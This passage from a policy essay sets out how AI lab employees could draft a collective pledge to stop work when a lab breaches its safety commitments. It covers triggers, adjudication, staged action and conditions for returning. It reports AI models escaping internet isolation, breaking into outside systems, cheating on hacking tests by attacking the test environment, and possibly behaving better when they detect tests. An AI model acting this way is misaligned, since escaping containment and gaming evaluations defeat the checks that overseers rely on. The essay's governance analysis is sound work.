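> The purpose of this pledge is to ensure that people who do not profit from a model check it before anyone uses it. The adjudicator will interpret each trigger according to that purpose.

If the pledge states the purpose of its triggers, an adjudicator could refuse to count two vague pages as a risk report and could excuse a good report delayed by a website fault. But agreeing on the purpose is difficult, because a signatory who wants to slow AI down and one who only wants better checks might accept the same list of triggers and still disagree about what it is for.

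An anti-avoidance clause deals with the lab's conduct more directly. Tax laws often deny a benefit if getting it was a main purpose of an arrangement. A pledge could use a similar test, but signatories would need evidence of the lab's motives. Anthropic published security reasons for its May 2025 change, so it would very probably have passed. The alternative is to look only at the effect:

> If the lab changes a definition, a test, a company structure or who has access to information, and then does something that a trigger would have covered on the day we signed, the trigger has fired, whatever the lab's reason.

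In the Anthropic case, the adjudicator would then have to decide whether a skilled employee could have stolen Opus 4. An outside security team could investigate that without having to establish anyone's intent. But the clause would also penalise the change to six-monthly testing, even if the tests became much better.

Timing could separate some of these cases:

> If the lab weakens a requirement in the 60 days before releasing a model, the old requirement applies to that model unless the lab shows that the change made the model safer.

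This would have covered Anthropic's change but not Google's, which came more than a year before the contract. A lab willing to wait could avoid the trigger by making its changes early.

Signatories could go further and treat any change to a definition as a trigger. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, so signatories would have faced a possible walkout almost every month. Many loan agreements handle changes in accounting rules more gently, with the parties calculating the borrower's limits under the old rules until both sides agree on an amendment. A pledge could likewise keep the old definition until the adjudicator approves the new one. That takes the adjudicator's time, and it works only while someone still measures what the old definition requires.

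Several overlapping triggers make avoidance harder still. Suppose a trigger misses 40% of real breaches and has a 3% chance of firing falsely each year. Four such triggers, if independent, would all miss the same breach only about 2.6% of the time, but the chance of at least one false trigger in a year would rise to about 11%. The 2.6% figure is too optimistic, because a lab trying to avoid the pledge will look for conduct that sets off none of the four. Triggers that rely on different evidence, such as a public document, a staff report and an outside inspection, would be harder to avoid together.

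### Keeping the line secret

A lab can't easily design around a trigger it doesn't know. Signatories could tell the lab that a pledge exists but leave the exact text with a lawyer. They could also publish a cryptographic hash of the text, a short code that is easy to compute from the text but impractical to reverse. When they reveal the text, anyone can confirm that it hasn't changed by checking that it produces the same code. They should add a long random string to the text before computing the code, because otherwise the lab could test likely wordings until one matched.

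But a secret line can't deter the lab from crossing it, and managers who would have respected it don't get the chance. It may not stay secret either, since signatories need to know what they are promising. If each of 100 people has a 2% chance of leaking the text, the chance that it gets out is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

An undetected leak would be worse than publication, because the lab could plan around the line while signatories thought it was safe.

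It would be better to publish the line but keep secret how the adjudicator will check it. The adjudicator could choose at random which releases to examine, or keep some test questions private. Managers would know what they must not do, but not when the adjudicator would check. However, the lab would have to allow the inspections, and could learn about them from the documents the adjudicator requests.

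### Leaders who want a reason to hold back

Publishing the line also helps if some of the lab's leaders agree with it. Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators. A leader who wants to delay a risky release has to justify the delay to investors, and the prospect of a costly walkout provides a business reason for it.

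Anthropic's experience with its own policy gives this idea some support. Making models resistant to jailbreaks took work from many teams with other priorities, and Karnofsky believes the company managed it because everyone knew it was a public goal with leadership's support. When somebody proposed weakening the safeguards, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next report. But he is describing a company policy, and there is no public case of a lab's leaders using a staff pledge this way.

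Staff resistance can also worry a lab's customers. The New York Times reported in March 2026 that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google, partly because it had dropped a contract after staff protests in 2018. Google's leaders could have cited that reluctance as a reason to stay out of classified work, but it also gave them a reason to reassure the Pentagon, and they signed an agreement with it the next month.

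A leader's choice between these may depend on what the trigger requires. Karnofsky found that safety goals worked best when they were ambitious but achievable, and he warns that people tend to follow only the letter of a requirement they think unreasonable. A manager can avoid a walkout over unfinished tests by finishing them. But Anthropic cites RAND, a research organisation, as calling security against the most capable states "currently not possible". If a pledge requires that level of security, even a sympathetic manager can only stop work or look for a way around the text.

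## Warnings, review periods and the conditions for ending the action

Even a manager willing to comply with a pledge needs time to do it. If signatories walk out as soon as someone reports a breach, she has no chance to fix the problem or point out that the report is wrong. A pledge can instead call for action in stages, starting with the least disruptive steps.

| Stage | What happens | What it costs if the lab did nothing wrong |
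|---|---|---|
| Private query | The adjudicator asks the lab what happened | A few hours of work |
| Formal notice | The adjudicator tells the lab and all signatories which trigger may have fired | Some embarrassment and worry |
| Finding | The adjudicator rules | Several days of gathering evidence |
| Cure period | The lab can put the breach right | An unnecessary repair |
| Limited action | Signatories stop work on one model | A delay to that model |
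| Full action | Signatories stop all work | Pay, perhaps careers, and a threat they can't repeat |

The steps near the top of this table should resolve most false alarms. Suppose signatories at several labs report 100 possible breaches, of which 10 are real. If every report started a walkout, 90 of the walkouts would be mistakes. Suppose instead that private queries clear up 60 of the 90 false reports, and adjudicators dismiss 27 of the other 30 but wrongly dismiss one real breach. That leaves 12 findings against the labs, of which 9, or 75%, are correct. A signatory who wouldn't give up her job over a 10% chance that the lab had done wrong might well do so at 75%.

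Stages therefore let signatories choose an earlier and less certain trigger, such as a single monitoring alert.

### The case against waiting

The lab can finish what it is doing while the adjudicator deliberates. Suppose that in three of the nine correct findings the lab has already trained or released the model by the time anyone walks out. Acting at once would have produced 90 false triggers and no missed ones. Acting in stages produces 3 false triggers, 1 missed one and 3 that come too late. If *F* is the harm from a false trigger and *M* the harm from a missed or late one, stages are better when

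90*F* > 3*F* + 4*M*

which means when *M* is less than about 22 times *F*. A signatory who thinks a missed trigger is nine times as bad as a false one should want stages, while one who thinks it is a hundred times as bad should want to act immediately.

A lab can restart a training run before signatories finish a review. When OpenAI described its safety pause on 18 August 2026, it hadn't said when its largest training run would resume, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. It restarted the run ten days later. A four-week review begun on the day of the statement would have ended in mid-September, more than two weeks after the restart.

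Delay also gives a lab time to isolate the people who raised the concern. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers in early October 2026 for what the company called a "breach of trust". NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) identifies them as Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information. The three researchers weren't organising a pledge, but signatories who lost their most active colleagues during a review would find it hard to continue, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

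People's resolve can also fade. The staff revolt at OpenAI in November 2023 was over within days, while anger was still high. By contrast, four weeks passed between OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in and its August statement. If 2% of remaining signatories changed their minds each day, a group of 300 would shrink to about 277 after four days and 170 after four weeks, which would be too few for a pledge that needed 200.

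But signatories' resolve can also grow during a review. Much of the worst information about the Hugging Face break-in came out weeks later, and signatories who were unsure in July might have been readier to act in late August. A review can bring people together, but probably only if it produces evidence.

### Notice and cure periods elsewhere

Cure periods in loan agreements depend on the kind of breach. A borrower who misses a principal payment often gets no cure period, while one who misses an interest payment may get a few business days. For a repairable breach, such as sending accounts late, 30 days is common. Lenders often allow no cure period when the borrower breaks a promise not to do something, such as sell a factory, because the borrower usually can't undo the sale.

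A pledge could allow a cure period, which is time to fix a breach before employees act, only for breaches that the lab can fix. For example, a lab can finish an incomplete safety test, but it can't recall model weights that it has published for anyone to download, so a cure period there would only delay the employees' response.

Under the US National Labor Relations Act, a union that wants to change an existing contract must normally give 60 days' notice, and can't strike over the change until the notice period and the contract have both run out. Workers with no union contract generally don't have to give notice before striking. Hospital unions must give ten days' notice of any strike so that the hospital can arrange care for its patients.

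The hospital rule is the most useful one for AI staff. If everyone who monitors a lab's models walked out at once, they could cause the kind of accident that signatories fear. A pledge should exempt the people who contain and monitor running models, or at least give the lab time to shut those models down safely.

Under British law, a union planning a strike at Google DeepMind's London office must notify the employer at least seven days before the strike ballot opens. It must then give ten days' notice of the strike itself, down from 14 before the Employment Rights Act 2025 changed the rule on 18 February 2026. With two weeks for postal voting, the process takes about a month. The law protects only strikes that are mainly about matters such as pay and working conditions, so a strike over a military contract may not be protected.

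The same Act made a successful strike ballot valid for twelve months instead of six. A union can therefore complete the slow process of balloting early and call a strike later on ten days' notice. Signatories can likewise choose the adjudicator, agree on the questions and find an outside tester before anything goes wrong.

Alex Turner's framework for military contracts nominally caps reviews at ten days, and the company can go ahead if a review misses the deadline. A pledge can reverse this default, so that the next stage begins if the lab hasn't answered in time.

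### Stopping while someone checks

OpenAI has adopted a rule of this kind for its own models. Under the system it described in August, a likely breach of a critical security boundary sends an urgent alert to its safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI can require a pause on weak evidence because pausing causes little disruption.

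The rule didn't work smoothly the following month. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to be cut off from the internet found a way to query a public chatbot. *What Would It Take to Restart?* (Zinner, 2026) summarises the company's incident report. Monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed. Staff were then confused about whether the run should have stopped, and it continued for about two and a half hours after the alert. A short deadline doesn't help much unless everyone knows who has to act when it passes.

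Signatories can ask for a similar pause during their own review. If the lab agrees to stop running the model under review, the adjudicator can take a week without much risk. If the lab refuses, signatories can begin the limited action immediately and stop working on that model. The lab can hardly call this extreme, since OpenAI paused some work on Astra when it first suspected that the model was Critical.

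A limited action is weaker if the lab can move other engineers onto the model, so it works best when the signatories include people whose approval or expertise the project needs.

### What would justify going back

Managers need an exit condition so that they know what they have to do to end the walkout. Without one, they may decide that nothing will satisfy the signatories and stop trying. An exit condition also keeps signatories from arguing among themselves, a few weeks into a stoppage, about whether the lab has done enough.

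OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards is a poor model for an exit condition, because the company hasn't published the standard those safeguards must meet. In practice the halt lasts until OpenAI decides that its safeguards are good enough, and nobody can use that condition to check whether OpenAI decided correctly.

OpenAI's framework does require more than this promise suggests. For each safeguard, staff are supposed to choose a way of measuring how well it works and an "efficacy threshold" that it must reach. The Safety Advisory Group then reviews the results. Thresholds should therefore exist inside the company, but OpenAI doesn't promise to publish them before it makes a decision, and it says that the safeguards listed in its appendix aren't "a definitive checklist". It could therefore set a threshold after seeing the results,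 at a level the safeguard already meets.

Other labs' frameworks have a similar gap. They describe in some detail how capable a model must be before the lab has to act, but in much less detail how good the safeguards must be before it can resume. Often the only requirement is that the risk be "acceptable". The main exception is security against theft of model weights, where Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to five levels of protection defined by RAND.

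OpenAI's restarts show why the conditions for ending an action should be set in advance. OpenAI said it put new safety and security requirements in place before the August restart. It also reported a test, based on the Hugging Face break-in, that gave models very hard hacking tasks they could cheat on by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests with its usual safeguards off, while Astra never tried. This is evidence that Astra behaves better. But OpenAI hadn't said beforehand what result would justify a restart, and the research model got out through the chatbot only 23 days after the large run resumed.

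OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models again. It resumed on 1 October but announced this only on 23 October, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. If signatories had stopped work until the lab showed it had closed the gap, the public would have heard about the restart three weeks after it happened, too late to object. An exit condition should require the lab to publish its evidence before it resumes.

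*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜) describes newer company guidelines that would make a careless restart harder. A member of another team looks for flaws in the safety argument and writes a "dissent report", to which the training team has to respond. Each of the senior leaders who review the argument can then veto the run. Signatories could ask to see the dissent report, and would probably learn more from it than from the argument it criticises. However, the reviewers all work for OpenAI, and the guidelines still don't specify what evidence would be enough.

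### Two thresholds

In their 2023 paper *Coordinated Pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model failed a set of tests, its developer would pause some of its research and tell the other developers, who would pause related work too. They would study the danger, put precautions in place, and resume only after meeting a separate safety threshold, which would be harder to meet than the one for avoiding a pause.

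Developers could pause voluntarily, agree by contract to pause, or hire the same auditor and all pause if any of their models failed. A law could also require them to pause. In every version the other developers stop as well, which partly answers the objection that a cautious lab just falls behind.

The second threshold needs to be higher because a lab can pass the first by luck. Suppose the pledge's trigger is an escape in any of 100 containment tests. A model that escapes 1% of the time will get through a repeat of those tests without escaping

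0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

of the time. If the lab may try three times, it has about a 75% chance of passing at least once without having repaired anything. Now suppose it has to complete 600 tests in a row without an escape. The same model would pass only about 0.2% of the time, and even a model that escapes once in 200 tests would pass only about 5% of the time.

Alaga and Schuett don't say what counts as adequate for each danger, so signatories would have to choose the number themselves. A clean result is also weaker evidence if the model detects the test and behaves better because of it. Outside testers can make their tests harder to detect but can't be sure they have succeeded.

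When a breach can't be undone, the pledge needs some other condition for ending the action. If a lab has published a model's weights, for example, signatories might agree to return once it accepts an outside check on its next release, or after a fixed time. If the pledged action is resignation, such a condition has no effect unless the lab also agrees to rehire those who left, which is another reason to prefer a stoppage.

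### A complete trigger clause

The following clause deals with one danger, a lab that keeps running models after one of them has escaped:

> (1) This pledge is meant to ensure that an outsider checks the repair after a model escapes, and the panel will interpret it accordingly. (2) The trigger fires if a model reaches the internet without permission and, more than 24 hours after an employee or monitoring system records this, the lab runs that model or any other model in the same environment, unless an outside tester approved by the panel has confirmed that the gap is closed. Any reply from an outside service, even an error message, counts as reaching the internet. "The lab" includes any company it controls or supplies with model weights. (3) Any signatory may report a possible breach to the panel. If the evidence is credible, the panel will treat the breach as proved unless the lab shows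 otherwise. It will not count silence against the lab where the law forbids an answer. (4) The panel is the five people on the attached list, none of whom may own shares in an AI lab or be paid by one. It decides by majority whether the whole trigger is more likely than not to have fired. (5) The panel will first ask the lab privately, and the lab will have two business days to answer. If that does not settle the matter, the panel will notify the lab and all signatories, and rule within five business days. If the lab does not stop running the models in the meantime, we will stop work on them on the first business day after the notice. (6) If the panel finds a breach, the lab will have five business days to stop running the models or have an outside tester confirm the repair. If it does neither, we will stop all work on the next business day, except work needed to contain or monitor models.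 (7) We will return to work when the lab has published an account of the breach, an outside tester has run 600 escape tests on the repaired system without an escape, and the panel has confirmed both. The panel must decide within five business days of receiving the results. The action ends after 90 days in any case. (8) This pledge takes effect when 200 employees have signed it and expires on 31 December 2027. A breach before that date still counts.

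Two details in the second paragraph come from the September escape. Some of OpenAI's models had received replies saying that an outside service had shut down. The monitor sometimes classified these as failed attempts to reach the internet, although a reply proves that the model had got through. OpenAI also planned a fresh training run instead of resuming training of the model that escaped, so a trigger that covered only that model would not have applied to the new run.

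This hypothetical case, set in 2027, shows how the clause might work if the lab carries out the repair itself and refuses an outside check.

| Date | What happens | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 March, 10 a.m. | A monitor records that a model has reached the internet. The lab blocks the route and carries on | The monitor misses it, so the 24 hours never begin |
| Tuesday 2 March, 10 a.m. | The trigger fires | No signatory knows |
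| Wednesday 3 March | A signatory reports it, and the panel sends a private query | She fears breaking her confidentiality agreement and says nothing |
| Friday 5 March | The lab answers that it has fixed the problem. The panel gives formal notice | The lab works out who reported it and removes her access |
| Monday 8 March | The lab is still running the models, so signatories stop work on them | Other engineers take over |
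| Friday 12 March | The panel finds a breach | The panel can't establish whether the models share an environment |
| Friday 19 March | The cure period ends without an outside check | The lab finishes the training run on Wednesday |
| Monday 22 March | Signatories stop all work except containment and monitoring | Too few of them keep their promise |
| Thursday 8 April | The lab has relented. It publishes its account, and a tester completes 600 clean tests | The model recognised the tests |
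| Thursday 15 April | The panel confirms the results, and work resumes the next day | The lab refuses to take some people back |

If the lab had never relented, the action would have ended on 20 June.

Signatories stop working on the affected models six days after the trigger fires, and stop all other work two weeks after that. In July 2026, OpenAI's models were inside Hugging Face's systems within a week of the tests resuming, so even the limited action might have come too late. To prevent an accident that fast, signatories could let the panel ask for a pause on the day it receives a report, and stop work on the model the next morning if the lab refuses. They would sometimes lose a few days' work over a false alarm, which is a much smaller loss than a mistaken walkout.
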